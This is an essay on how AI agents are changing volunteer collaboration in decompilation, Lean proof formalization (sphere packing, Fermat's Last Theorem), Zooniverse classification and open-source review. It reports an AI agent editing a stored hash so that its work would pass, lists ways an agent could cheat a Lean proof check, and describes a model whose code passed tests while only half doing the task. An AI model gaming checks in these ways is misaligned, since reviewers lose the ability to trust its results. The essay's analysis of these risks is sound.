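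Lewis moved on to other work on the same games. He announced a playable modern version in *Snowboard Kids 2 is Recompiled* in June, then finished decompiling the first game that summer. But Lewis led his own project. Volunteers who used to match a few easy functions for other people's projects may have acted quite differently. There seems to be no public count of how many stopped.

The projects' public change histories could partly answer this question by showing how many people contributed each month before and after late 2025. But they do not show whether a contributor wrote the code or ran an agent overnight. According to Koebler, Street could no longer keep track of which projects were mainly the work of people.

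## Formalizing proofs in shared Lean projects

Formalizing a proof means writing it in a language that lets a computer check every step. The check is as strict as the byte-for-byte comparison in decompilation, and project leaders have similarly used it to divide a long proof into small pieces and invite others to supply them. Twice in 2026, an AI company finished formalizing a famous theorem while such a project was still working on it. The mathematicians were already confident that both theorems were true. They mainly wanted to understand the arguments better and build a library of code for later work, and a proof can pass the check without advancing either goal.

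### How a blueprint divides a proof

A formal proof has to include everything, even the obvious steps that a proof written for people skips and the earlier results it only cites, so a team may need years to write one. Project leaders divide the work using a *blueprint*, a document in ordinary mathematical language that breaks the argument into definitions and *lemmas* (intermediate results) and records which depend on which.

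One such project concerned sphere packing, the problem of filling as much space as possible with equal balls that do not overlap. In 2016, the mathematician Maryna Viazovska proved that in eight-dimensional space an arrangement called the E8 lattice is the best possible. It fills π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25.4%. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, explain how the proof works. It relies on an earlier theorem about smooth functions *f* that fade quickly far from the origin. Let *f̂* be the Fourier transform of *f*, which describes *f* as a mixture of waves. Suppose that:

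- *f* is not zero everywhere;
- *f*(*x*) is zero or negative whenever *x* is at least 1 away from the origin;
- *f̂*(*x*) is never negative.

Then no packing can fill a larger share of space than

**(*f*(0) / *f̂*(0)) × the volume of a ball of radius ½**

Viazovska found a function for which this limit is exactly π⁴/384. The E8 lattice reaches the limit, so nothing can beat it.

One person can prove the general limit without knowing Viazovska's function, while someone else works on the inequalities that show the function meets the conditions. The team first writes each lemma's statement in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, and puts the word "sorry" where the proof should go. Lean then accepts the lemma provisionally, so other contributors can use it before it is proved. Whoever proves it needs to know only the statements it relies on. According to Scientific American's *What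 happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*, contributors to the sphere packing project could reserve one of these subtasks online.

When somebody replaces a "sorry" with a proof, Lean's *kernel*, a small program at its core, checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. The check takes almost none of the organizer's time. Contributors can use anything in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, one of Mathlib's maintainers, wrote in a 2026 Xena blog post, *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, that the library has 2.3 million lines of code written over nine years.

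### What Lean does not check

Lean checks that a proof establishes its statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Hariharan and colleagues' paper describes a packing in words as a set of centers in which any *x* and *y* are at least a positive distance *r* apart. Taken literally, this includes the case where *x* and *y* are the same point. The distance is then zero, so no packing could contain even one ball. Readers assume without noticing that *x* and *y* are different, and the project's Lean code states it. Lean would also have accepted the definition without this condition. Somebody would have noticed this mistake when trying to define the E8 packing, but a subtler one could last much longer.

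An agent could also cheat, as Claude did when it edited the stored hash in a decompilation project. It could change a definition to make the theorem easier, add a convenient axiom, or use Lean's programming features to interfere with the check. Reviewers look for all of these before trusting a machine's proof.

### The sphere packing project before and after Gauss

*The Sphere Packing Project* (Lean community), a history by the project's maintainers, traces the project to a meeting in Lausanne in November 2023. Sidharth Hariharan, an undergraduate on exchange from Imperial, wanted to learn the mathematics of Viazovska's proof from her by formalizing it. They set up the project in early 2024, and Viazovska wrote the first version of the blueprint. After she announced the project that May, three more mathematicians joined, two of them students.

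The team kept the code private at first, partly to protect Hariharan's master's project. On June 13, 2025, they made it public, along with a website and a dashboard of tasks. Outsiders began submitting proofs, and in October the team started weekly working sessions, called "packathons", that people could join online.

That autumn, the company Math, Inc. contacted the team. Its AI system, Gauss, had already filled 30 of the project's gaps, including a calculation that the team had struggled with for months. Math, Inc. submitted some of these proofs but then stopped writing, and the maintainers thought it had lost interest.

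They continued for more than two months, with increasing help from other AI systems. At a conference in December, Hariharan and Viazovska invited AI companies to take part. On January 30, 2026, Math, Inc.'s chief executive, Jesse Han, met Hariharan and asked for help with Viazovska's later proof for 24 dimensions. Hariharan suggested finishing dimension 8 first, and Han replied that Gauss had already finished it.

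Gauss took five days. It started from about 20,000 lines of human-written Lean and ended with 80,000, which a later cleanup reduced to 60,000. The maintainers checked that Gauss had not altered definitions or added axioms, and looked for programming tricks. During these checks, Gauss also completed dimension 24. The team and Math, Inc. announced the results together in February.

### Notice, credit and a student's thesis

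Both sides describe much the same events. Auguste Poiroux, a co-founder of Math, Inc., told Scientific American that the company was too small to both work on the project and improve Gauss, so it concentrated on Gauss. It later used the eight-dimensional proof as a test and was surprised when Gauss completed all of it. Poiroux said the company had been too excited to fully consider the consequences, could see why it might have seemed secretive, and would be more careful in future.

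Hariharan said the team was "very surprised" to see Math, Inc. solve a problem the team had worked on for two years. The team had planned to base a student's undergraduate thesis on part of the formalization. A student can still write a proof that already exists, but the work is less motivating when nobody needs the result, as with the decompilation hobbyists.

Credit was the easier problem to solve. The joint paper lists Poiroux as a co-author and explains that Gauss worked directly from the team's blueprint and code. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) describes the company as having "helped" to verify the results.

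Giving useful notice is harder, because reserving a subtask for someone works only if subtasks take a while to finish. If Math, Inc. had given notice on the day it started the successful run, the student would have had less than a week's warning. To protect the thesis, the two sides would have had to agree in advance that Gauss would not work on that part, or that the company would hold back its proof until the student had finished. Holding back the proof would have delayed the announcement, but it would have done little harm to mathematics because the theorem was not in doubt.

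The sphere packing team had some reason to expect something like this. Math, Inc. had announced in *Introducing Gauss, an agent for autoformalization* (2025) that it had finished formalizing the strong prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. Gauss took three weeks on that project, which mathematicians had also been working on. But Math, Inc. had been in direct contact with the sphere packing team and could easily have told them its plans.

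### With and without a human blueprint

For dimension 8, Gauss had a detailed plan and two years of human code. Hariharan (2026) invited questions about the result in *Discussion for Autoformalization*, on the Lean community's chat site. Poiroux replied that nobody at Math, Inc. had adjusted the blueprint or given Gauss mathematical hints, unlike in the prime number project. Birkbeck, a team member, believed that people had written all the key definitions. A coding agent listed 161 new definitions among Gauss's additions, but the ones Birkbeck looked at were mostly basic.

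For dimension 24, Poiroux said that Math, Inc. gave Gauss only the published paper. Gauss turned it into about 120,000 lines of Lean, according to Scientific American. *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026), from EPFL, Viazovska's university, reports over 200,000 lines and says the work took two weeks. The counts may refer to different versions.

Gauss therefore did not need a human blueprint to finish a major proof. It is harder to tell how much work the blueprint saved, because the 24-dimensional case is larger and came after Math, Inc. had seen Gauss succeed on a closely related proof. Gauss added about 12,000 lines a day in dimension 8. In dimension 24, the two counts imply between 8,600 and 14,300 lines a day, so its pace was similar without a blueprint. If the blueprint helped, it probably reduced how much Gauss had to write.

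A blueprint also influences the kind of proof produced. The sphere packing team chose a new, more algebraic proof of the key inequalities because it looked easier to formalize, and picked definitions that others could build on. If Gauss works from a paper without a blueprint, it makes those choices itself.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Under Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Since 2024, Buzzard has led a community project to formalize a more modern proof, with £1 million over five years from the EPSRC, a British research council. The grant proposal committed the project to reducing the theorem to results known in the 1980s in that time, not to completing the proof, as Buzzard explained in *On the ingredients for Fermat*.

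In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to produce a complete proof of about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib. Anthropic reports that several earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after the company switched to Prove2Me, a platform developed at Columbia University.

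Prove2Me keeps a graph of theorem statements and the links between them, much like a blueprint that agents extend as they work. The work is divided into "cards", each containing one statement and, eventually, its proof. An agent can prove a card by assuming other cards, which then need proofs of their own. The graph also shows which statements are still open, so an agent does not have to remember the whole project. Like volunteers, the agents needed someone to divide the work and keep track of it. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab's site, describes Prove2Me as open to people and agents working in parallel, although people did very little in the Fermat run beyond writing the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally suggesting priorities, such as finishing a theorem by Barry Mazur soon.

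The agents built on human work. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof relies on Mathlib, and its opening follows the Imperial project's blueprint. The agents also adapted 106 files, with credit, from the Imperial project and an earlier formalization called flt-regular. Those are only about 0.2% of the proof's 60,474 files, but that share understates how much the agents relied on human work, because it excludes Mathlib and some of the adapted files supplied parts of the difficult machinery. The agents' main argument covers only prime exponents of 17 and above, and as Buzzard pointed out, flt-regular had already dealt with the smaller odd primes.

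The run used about six billion output tokens. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimates that these would cost $300,000 at the list price of a comparable model. The estimate leaves out other costs, including staff time, and Buzzard's grant pays for more than a proof, so the estimate and the grant can't really be compared.

Anthropic emailed Buzzard about the proof while he was at a music festival with poor phone reception. He assumed the sender was a crank and got the full news about a week later. As in the sphere packing case, the project's leader apparently learned of the work only after it was finished, but before the public did. Buzzard was able to examine the proof before Anthropic announced it on September 4.

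### What Buzzard thinks the proof achieves

The full headline of Xena's *FLT* (2026) says that Anthropic has beaten Buzzard to it. In it, Buzzard congratulated the company and confirmed that the proof passed when he compiled it and ran a standard checking tool. The proof achieves some of his project's aims and goes further than he had promised by also proving the 1980s results.

But he thinks mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about Fermat's Last Theorem from it. He was already 99.9% sure the existing proof was right, and most number theorists were completely sure. As far as he could tell, the agents followed the early literature faithfully and added no new ideas.

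Buzzard also still has to contribute basic objects from modern number theory to Mathlib and write an interactive guide to the modern proof, as he promised. Anthropic formalized the older proof, and he doubts that the company will write a guide to the modern one.

Buzzard is excited about formalizing new research as it appears. If agents can formalize thousands of pages in 11 days, they can look for gaps in papers that few people have checked carefully. Authors in his field sometimes rely on results that are "known to the experts", and a formalization would show exactly what they had assumed. Buzzard has long worried about this in the Langlands program, a large set of results and conjectures that connects number theory to other fields. For him, the Fermat proof is therefore mainly a test of a tool he wants to use elsewhere.

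### Checking that a statement says what is meant

If a theorem uses only familiar definitions, a person can check its statement quickly, however long the proof. Buzzard describes receiving a 1,076-line formal proof, written by an AI, that answered a 60-year-old question in algebraic geometry. Checking it took him less than five minutes. He skimmed it for malicious code, since a Lean file can run commands on a computer, then confirmed that the statement used only concepts from Mathlib and expressed the intended theorem, and that the proof compiled.

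The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is just as easy to read. Anthropic used a tool called comparator to confirm that the proof established exactly the statement in a short reference file and used only Lean's three standard axioms. A second checker, written independently of Lean's kernel, also accepted the proof. According to The Next Web, Buzzard had an agent flag every line that was not part of a definition or a proof, then inspected the roughly 100 lines it found. He concluded that cheating was extremely unlikely.

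Reading the intermediate statements takes much longer. The proof uses 29,511 theorems, and an expert spending five minutes on each would need about 2,460 hours. Nobody has to read them to trust the final result, because a badly worded lemma cannot weaken a final statement that is correct and fully proved. Reading them matters if somebody wants to reuse a lemma or to know whether the agents really formalized Wiles's argument.

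Agents now check statements too. During the Fermat run, they usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and caught several false ones early. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used one agent to compare parts of the proof with the original papers and a second to challenge the first's report. Some of the Lean statements were narrower than the published ones. For example, the papers define a "modular" elliptic curve by its geometry, while the Lean version requires only that two lists of numbers agree at almost all primes. Asher could not find a proof in the code connecting the two definitions, but none of the differences was a mathematical error.

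Organizers could split this work among volunteers by giving each person a different statement and the relevant page of a paper. But most beginners would not know enough number theory to compare the two. An expert is more useful, and agents can already produce the first comparison for the expert to check.

### Turning machine code into library code

The sphere packing project's maintainers found Gauss's code impressive but not good enough to merge, and invited volunteers to the weekly packathons to help shorten, reorganize and generalize it. Gauss sometimes wrote proofs hundreds of lines long. It also proved that 4 = 2 + 2 and repeated special cases of results already in Mathlib. Hariharan and colleagues report that cutting the code from 80,000 lines to 60,000 was harder than generating the proof.

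The Fermat proof has more of the same problems. In an assessment Anthropic published, Claude noted that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one in another file word for word, and that one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. Each card's proof was written without much regard for the others. This let dozens of agents work at once, but a library needs one general version of each result that everybody can use. Benkler's third condition for volunteer projects, that combining the pieces should take little effort, therefore holds for a proof that only has to pass Lean but not for a library.

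Some of the cleanup is still easy to divide. A contributor can shorten a proof or replace a duplicate, and Lean immediately shows whether anything has broken. Updating the Fermat proof to a newer version of Lean meant repairing 5,672 files individually, each a small task with a clear test. Such tasks suit volunteers and agents equally well.

Choosing the right level of generality is harder to divide into small tasks, because one definition can affect hundreds of later proofs. In the chat discussion, Birkbeck pointed to a quantity that Gauss had defined for one family of matrix groups when Mathlib already covered a larger family. He thought in February that AI systems still had trouble making a result more general than their immediate goal required. Newer models may be better at this, but six months later the Fermat agents also proved many restricted versions of famous theorems.

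Even good code has to wait for a reviewer. The Next Web reports that Mathlib has around 3,000 open submissions, over 600 of them active in the review queue, and that it does not currently accept reviews by AI. Mathlib also requires contributors to understand everything an AI has written for them. Submitting more machine-written code therefore lengthens the queue, which volunteers can help shorten by reviewing. The sphere packing project had a milder version of this problem before Gauss finished. Cameron Freer, a research scientist who had developed Lean tools for Claude, made 36 submissions in a few weeks, and the maintainers had merged 16 by the time they wrote their history.

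Claude suggested that people could use its Fermat files as a reference when writing new Mathlib code, rather than copying them. This would leave the main design decisions to mathematicians. Agents could still draft most of the code, as long as the person submitting it understood it.

### Choosing what to formalize

In both cases, people chose the theorem. Math, Inc. picked sphere packing as a test for Gauss, and a researcher at Anthropic wanted to see whether Claude could make progress on Fermat. Agents made most of the smaller choices. In the Fermat run, they decided which intermediate theorems they needed and which to attempt next. In an older project, the people who wrote the blueprint would have made many of these choices. The agents in the Fermat run proved about 30,300 intermediate theorems, including some that the final proof did not use.

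Buzzard now uses AI to help plan and write Lean code for his own project. For a workshop in July, he chose an area of number theory that the project needed. He had two models write an explanation of the area from classic papers, which served as the plan, then gave it to the company Logos, whose system turned mathematics into Lean. The system found a counterexample to one of the claims. The models had described a standard construction incorrectly, and Buzzard had missed the mistake when he read their explanation.

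Volunteers can in principle share this job, since anyone can suggest a theorem. But one suggestion can keep agents busy for days, and a project needs far fewer suggestions than it once needed proofs. Suggesting theorems, like choosing research directions in AI safety, also depends on knowing what other researchers will find useful. The sphere packing team included a general result about modular forms in its blueprint because it wanted the result for Mathlib, though the main theorem did not require it. Gauss proved the result, but the cleanup removed it as unnecessary. Birkbeck asked for it back, and Poiroux restored it the same day.

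In a small experiment, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, the result that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The agents worked together through Prove2Me and finished in three days. A few volunteers could now attempt a project of that size without a grant or a company's help, though they would need to know enough mathematics to choose a worthwhile theorem and check its statement.

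## Classifying galaxies and other images on Zooniverse

Lean can check a proof, but no program can settle whether a faint smudge in a telescope image has spiral arms. Projects on Zooniverse, a website where researchers post images and documents for the public to classify, therefore check answers by whether volunteers agree. Research teams have been adding machine learning to these projects for about 15 years, since long before language models could do much of the work. They often use image classifiers that learn from volunteers' answers.

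### How Galaxy Zoo turns votes into labels

Galaxy Zoo, which began in 2007 and led to Zooniverse, shows each volunteer a picture of a galaxy and asks a series of questions. An early one is whether the galaxy is smooth or has features. Only volunteers who see features go on to questions such as whether it has spiral arms.

The project then calculates a *vote fraction* for each answer, which is the share of people who gave it. If 32 of 40 volunteers see features, the fraction for features is 0.8. If 24 of those 32 then see spiral arms, the fraction for arms is 0.75. Researchers can set their own threshold, for instance by studying only galaxies in which at least 80% of people saw arms.

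With *n* independent votes, the typical error in a vote fraction is

**√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)**

where *p* is the fraction that an unlimited crowd would give. If *p* is 0.8, the error is about 18 percentage points with five votes and six points with 40. More votes do not help if the image is so blurred that everybody misses the same faint arms.

### Training a classifier on the votes

Zoobot is a neural network trained to predict these fractions. Given a new image, it estimates what share of volunteers would see spiral arms. *The detectability of bars at high redshift* (2026) reports that the public versions of Zoobot were trained on all previously published Galaxy Zoo datasets, which contain millions of volunteers' responses.

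A new telescope produces images that look different, so Zoobot needs some new votes from volunteers. *Euclid* (2026) reports that 9,976 volunteers made 2.9 million classifications (each is one person's answers about one image) of 114,000 galaxies from Euclid, a European space telescope. Zoobot then predicted vote fractions for a catalogue of 380,111 galaxies. Volunteers would have needed to make 9.7 million classifications to cover the whole catalogue at the same rate of about 25 per galaxy.

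Zoobot can also filter the images volunteers see. *Galaxy Zoo* (2025) describes the Cosmic Dawn campaign, in which at least 40 volunteers classified each of the first 16,671 images. The team trained Zoobot further on those votes, then ran it alongside volunteers on the next 30,676. Zoobot quickly removed the smooth, round galaxies, which the team expected people to find dull, and left the more complicated ones for volunteers.

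In *active learning*, the classifier selects the images whose labels would improve it the most, usually those it classifies with the least confidence, and the project collects extra votes on them. In an earlier campaign, most galaxies went to at least five volunteers, while those selected by active learning received more than 30 votes, according to *The effects of image augmentations when training machine learning models in astronomy* (2026).

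### Backyard Worlds with and without a filter

Two sister projects show the effect of having a machine choose the images. In Backyard Worlds: Planet 9, which started in 2017, volunteers watch short animations made from infrared images that NASA's WISE telescope took over several years. They look for nearby objects, which shift slightly against the distant stars. Most of the targets are brown dwarfs, which are heavier than planets but too light to shine like ordinary stars. The patches of sky are chosen at random, and *Spitzer Follow-up of Extremely Cold Brown Dwarfs* (2020) notes that the project encourages people to report any moving object missing from the literature.

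One of the volunteers was Dan Caselden, a software engineer with little previous interest in astronomy. He thought AI could do this work and developed a program to find the most promising patches (Cooper, 2025, *In the Zooniverse, AI can’t take the citizen out of citizen science*). In 2023 the team launched a second project, Cool Neighbors, which shows people only the patches his program selects.

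Meisner, Caselden and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Cool Neighbors*. Volunteers on Cool Neighbors made about three times as many classifications per unit of time, and each registered participant made two to five times as many in total. In a survey of advanced participants, most said the use of AI did not put them off.

The comparison is not a controlled experiment. Volunteers chose which project to join, and some of the keenest from Planet 9 may have raised the average on Cool Neighbors. The newer project also centers the candidate on the screen and inverts the colors, which makes each image quicker to judge. More classifications also don't necessarily mean more discoveries.

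The slower method used by Backyard Worlds: Planet 9 has found objects that a filter might have removed, including the first two known "extreme T subdwarfs", cold brown dwarfs with an unusual composition. *New Candidate Extreme T Subdwarfs from the Backyard Worlds* (2021) argues that the project is good at finding such atypical objects because people look for anything that moves, whereas traditional searches select objects by color. A filter trained on typical brown dwarfs could miss unusual ones, as a color search can.

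Caselden is a clear case of a volunteer moving to more expert work, but he did the automating himself rather than being displaced by it. He was one of more than 85,000 people on Planet 9, and few of the others could have written the program.

### Two forecasts about volunteers

Kevin Schawinski, an astrophysicist who co-founded Galaxy Zoo, thought in 2017 that machine learning had largely replaced crowdsourcing. "We don't need half a million people to go click away at galaxies anymore," he told The Last Word on Nothing, a science blog. Galaxy Zoo had sorted about a million objects, and he expected future surveys to produce a billion or a trillion.

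About 30,000 volunteers identified the animals in more than three million photographs from hidden cameras in Tanzania for a wildlife project called Snapshot Serengeti. Computer scientists then trained a model that could classify 99.3% of the images as accurately as people. Ali Swanson, the project's founder, told Pacific Standard's *Will Artificial Intelligence Make Citizen Scientists Obsolete?* that this would not reduce volunteers' engagement, because so many ecology projects were producing data that the demand for volunteers was "nowhere near being met".

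In Swanson's own project, the model left volunteers only 0.7% of three million images, or 21,000, which is fewer than one per volunteer. Even if ten people looked at each image, that would be only seven images per volunteer. Her forecast therefore depended on new projects appearing faster than machines finished the old ones.

Zooniverse's figures suggest that this has happened. In a January 2024 talk, Trouille (2024), who leads the platform, reported a total of 780 million classifications, including 65 million from 2023. Zooniverse's *One BILLION Classifications!* (2026) reports that the total passed one billion in June 2026. As an earlier baseline, Climate Home News reported that volunteers made five million classifications in one week of the 2020 lockdowns, four times the usual number.

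| Period | Average classifications per month |
|---|---|
| Before the 2020 lockdowns | about 5.4 million |
| 2023 | about 5.4 million |
| January 2024 to June 2026 | about 7.3 million |
| March and April 2026 | more than 10 million |

Volunteers had made ten million classifications in a month only a handful of times before, including during the lockdowns, according to Zooniverse's *10 million classifications for citizen science month* (2026). The number of projects has grown from about 400 in January 2024 to more than 550. One of the new ones, Rubin Comet Catchers, uses images from the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, whose surveys produce far more data than any crowd could sort. It had passed two million classifications by October 2025 (Lintott, *Rubin Comet Catchers passes 2 million classifications*, 2025).

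Schawinski was right about galaxies, though. The Euclid campaign needed fewer than 10,000 people, not half a million. Classifying a billion galaxies 25 times each would take 25 billion classifications, 25 times as many as Zooniverse's volunteers have ever made. People still enjoy the work. A Galaxy Zoo project using James Webb Space Telescope images had almost a million classifications after 200 days, according to Galaxy Zoo's *Almost 1 Million Classifications on GZ JWST!* (2025). But the project had over 300,000 galaxies, so each had only about three classifications on average, too few for reliable vote fractions.

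It is less clear whether Swanson was right about people. Registered volunteers rose from 2.6 million in January 2024 to three million in April 2026, but that count includes people who left years ago. None of these announcements gives the number of people active in a given year.

Classifications can increase without volunteers spending more hours, because filtering can make each one faster. In 2023, volunteers spent 1.6 million hours on the site, or about 89 seconds per classification. If the average has since fallen to 60 seconds, the recent pace of about 88 million classifications a year would take about 1.5 million hours, slightly less than in 2023.

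Zooniverse's published estimates of total hours conflict, so they do not settle this. In the talk, Trouille estimated 19.5 million hours up to January 2024. The June 2026 announcement gave a total of around 2,000 years of "full-time effort". This apparently means 24 hours a day, or about 17.5 million hours. The total cannot have fallen, so Zooniverse must have changed its method or made a mistake in one of the estimates.

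### What Zooniverse promises volunteers

About a third of active Zooniverse projects now use machine learning. Some use it to remove blank images or sort the rest before volunteers see them, some train a model on volunteers' answers, and some ask people to correct a model's output or review images it could not classify. *A New AI Ethics Framework for Zooniverse* (Burgess and Blickhan, 2026) introduced rules for such projects, which Zooniverse launched in September 2026 after a year of workshops and surveys.

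Under Zooniverse's framework, a project team should:

- state on the project's home page whether it uses machine learning, and label which tasks involve it;
- explain how and why it does so in some detail (saying that the data will train a model is not enough);
- report how well any model it trains is working;
- give volunteers a way to comment.

Zooniverse now checks for this information when it reviews new projects, and it has committed to updating the framework every year if necessary. Volunteers may not use tools such as ChatGPT to help them classify unless a project explicitly allows it, because researchers come to the site for human answers.

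These promises let volunteers make an informed choice of projects, but they do not guarantee work for beginners. The framework only advises teams to be careful, because if machines take the easy images, fewer people may be able to do what is left unless the project trains them.

Training volunteers can work well. Gravity Spy, a project on noise in gravitational-wave detectors, uses its classifier to lead volunteers from easy images to harder ones as they learn. But people can also use AI instead of learning. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Science* (Fortson, Crowston and colleagues, 2024) introduces a special journal issue in which one study found that novice birdwatchers learned less about birds when they used an AI assistant to identify them.

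A team that mainly wants results has little reason to build such training if a model can do the whole job. Ponti, Kasperowski and Gander (2022), in *Narratives of epistemic agency in citizen science classification projects*, examined 12 projects and found no guarantee that machine learning would replace volunteers or give them more interesting tasks. They expected that as AI improved, organizers would have to choose between efficiency and keeping people involved.

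### Discoveries outside the categories

Volunteers have sometimes found things that nobody asked them to look for. In 2007 Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch schoolteacher, was classifying galaxies for Galaxy Zoo when she noticed a strange blob beside one of them and asked about it on the project's forum. It was an enormous cloud of glowing gas, now called Hanny's Voorwerp ("object" in Dutch). Two years later, Galaxy Zoo volunteers discovered the Green Peas, a new class of small, bright green galaxies. On another project, people reading old ships' logs for weather data found they could trace the spread of Spanish flu through the Royal Navy.

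Gravity Spy's volunteers sort *glitches*, bursts of noise that can hide or imitate a gravitational wave. Each glitch appears as a picture of its frequency over time, and volunteers match its shape to one of the known classes. They can also compare unfamiliar shapes on the project's discussion boards. Fortson and colleagues report that volunteers have found new classes this way, which the team can add to the classifier's training.

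A classifier with a fixed list of categories could not have done this. Suppose its only categories are "smooth", "featured" and "camera fault", with probabilities that add up to 100%. It might give an object of a completely new kind a 90% probability of being "featured", because the other two categories fit even worse. A project that sends people only the low-confidence images would then never show them this one. The classifier could also label the central galaxy correctly but miss the blob next to it, as a hurried volunteer might have missed the Voorwerp.

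In one Galaxy Zoo campaign, volunteers could face up to 11 questions, the last of which was about rare features. Zoobot learned only from the answers to the first ten, because volunteers could choose several answers to the last one and Zoobot is designed for questions with a single answer.

### AnomalyMatch's search of the Hubble archive

Astronomers can also train a model specifically to look for oddities. O'Ryan and Gómez (2025), in *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Source Cutouts*, describe how they used a system called AnomalyMatch to search an archive of images from the Hubble Space Telescope. NASA publicized the results in January 2026. The search worked as follows:

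1. O'Ryan and Gómez, who work at the European Space Agency, started with three pictures of planet-forming disks seen from the side, a set of ordinary images, and millions of unlabeled ones.
2. A neural network learned to separate the odd images from the ordinary ones. It also learned from unlabeled images by taking its own confident guess about a slightly altered picture and practicing until it gave the same answer for a heavily altered version.
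3. The network ranked unlabeled images by how odd they seemed. The astronomers labeled some of the highest-ranked ones and trained it again, eventually using 375 anomalies and 1,025 ordinary images.
4. The finished model scored all 99.6 million images in two and a half days.
5. The astronomers inspected the top 5,000. Many were duplicates, which left 1,339 different objects for O'Ryan to classify.

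O'Ryan judged 163 of these 1,339 objects (12%) to be ordinary, so NASA's *AI Unlocks Hundreds of Cosmic Anomalies in Hubble Archive* exaggerates slightly when it says that the researchers confirmed more than 1,300 true anomalies. The other 1,176 included 629 merging galaxies, 140 possible gravitational lenses (galaxies whose gravity bends the light of something behind them) and 43 objects that he could not classify. In all, 810 of the 1,339 objects did not appear in the scientific literature, though some of those were ordinary.

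Volunteers could not realistically have done the same search. Five votes per image would have taken 498 million classifications, about half of all those ever made on Zooniverse. With AnomalyMatch, the final human step was small enough for one expert. At a minute per object, 1,339 objects would take about 22 hours, plus time to look them up in the literature.

AnomalyMatch could find kinds of object that were not in its training set, which a fixed list of categories would not have allowed. Early on, it gave a high score to a lensed quasar, a bright galactic core whose light gravity had split into several images, though it had not been trained on one. After the astronomers added that quasar to the training set, AnomalyMatch found four more.

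But the results still reflect what the astronomers taught it. Mergers made up 47% of both the anomalies in the training set and the final 1,339 objects. This may partly be because mergers are common and easy to recognize. O'Ryan and Gómez also don't estimate how many anomalies the search missed. They do know that objects that filled the whole picture tended to score low, and that the images were not prepared in a way that would bring out very faint features. The search also failed at its original aim, as it found no planet-forming disks that were new to science.

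Volunteers could check images further down the ranking. Five votes on each of the next 100,000 images would take 500,000 classifications, about as many as the Webb telescope project collected in roughly 100 days. O'Ryan and Gómez doubt that volunteers can recognize an anomaly as reliably as an expert, but volunteers could at least discard the obviously ordinary images before an expert reviews the rest. Galaxy Zoo: Weird & Wonderful has already combined machine and human searches for odd galaxies, though Zooniverse has listed it as paused.

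### Looking for surprises in filtered images

Filtering the images can make surprises easier to find, even if the filter removes some of them. Suppose a survey has a million images, 20 of them show something new, and volunteers have time to look at 50,000. If they look at random images, they will see one of the 20 on average. If a filter chooses the 50,000 and lets through 60% of the new objects, they will see 12. Filtering makes volunteers see fewer new objects only if it lets through less than 5% of them, because those objects are then less likely than ordinary images to reach a person.

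A filter that looks for one kind of object could keep unexpected ones from reaching volunteers. Cool Neighbors is designed to find brown dwarfs, and its volunteers have discovered many previously unknown moving objects, but they would probably never see something that looked nothing like a brown dwarf. A filter that selects uncertain images should pass on more unexpected objects, as long as the classifier is not confidently wrong about them. A filter trained to find anomalies should do better still.

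Adding some random images would not solve the problem. If 5,000 of the 50,000 images shown to volunteers were random, the chance that these included any of the 20 new objects would be about 10%. Random images are still useful for checking how often a filter makes common mistakes.

Gravity Spy's volunteers have found new things in images that a machine helped select, which is the best evidence that people can still do so. Aaron Meisner, who leads the Backyard Worlds projects, told Cooper that even a vastly better AI would not replace this human element, because each participant has a "pet interest". A model trained by one or two experts mostly learns what those experts find interesting, whereas thousands of people may each notice something different. Several models trained to look for different things could reproduce some of that variety, but someone would first have to think of those things.

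People also need to see enough of each image. The Voorwerp was next to the galaxy that van Arkel was supposed to classify, so a tight crop around the galaxy might have left it out. Zooniverse's framework similarly recommends linking to the whole page when volunteers check a machine's reading of a single word in a handwritten document.

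## Reviewing outside contributions to open-source software

On Zooniverse, beginners can check each other's work by voting on the same image. Voting would not work for changes to a widely used program, because most beginners could not spot a mistake that might reach millions of users. Open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone to use and change, instead rely on *maintainers*, who decide what goes into the official version. Agents have made code easier to write, but in most established projects a maintainer still has to read it.

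### How a small fix gets merged

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* takes newcomers through a process much like that of other large projects:

1. Somebody describes a bug or a possible improvement in an *issue*, a page on GitHub where people can discuss it. Maintainers label some of these "good first issue" because they are well documented, are not urgent and require no deep knowledge of the code.
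2. A contributor picks an issue and checks that nobody else has already submitted a fix.
3. The contributor changes a copy of the code, adds tests and opens a *pull request*, which asks the maintainers to adopt the change. Matplotlib's form asks why the change is necessary and whether the contributor used AI.
4. Automatic tests run on the new code.
5. A reviewer reads the code and asks for improvements, and the contributor makes them. A maintainer then *merges* the change into the official version or closes the request.

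Stenberg warns in *Approaching zero bugs?* that every merged fix may introduce new problems. He leads development of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. The project runs more than 200 automated jobs on each proposed change and still has people review it. The automated jobs take almost none of the maintainers' time, but the human review can take a lot.

### Why passing the tests is not enough

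Tests cover only the behavior that somebody thought to test. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Opus 4.8 had to write one function for printing a program's warnings and use it everywhere. The model used the function for the first line of a long warning, then sent the remaining lines directly to the screen. The output was correct, but if a maintainer later changes the function to save warnings in a file, only the first line will be saved.

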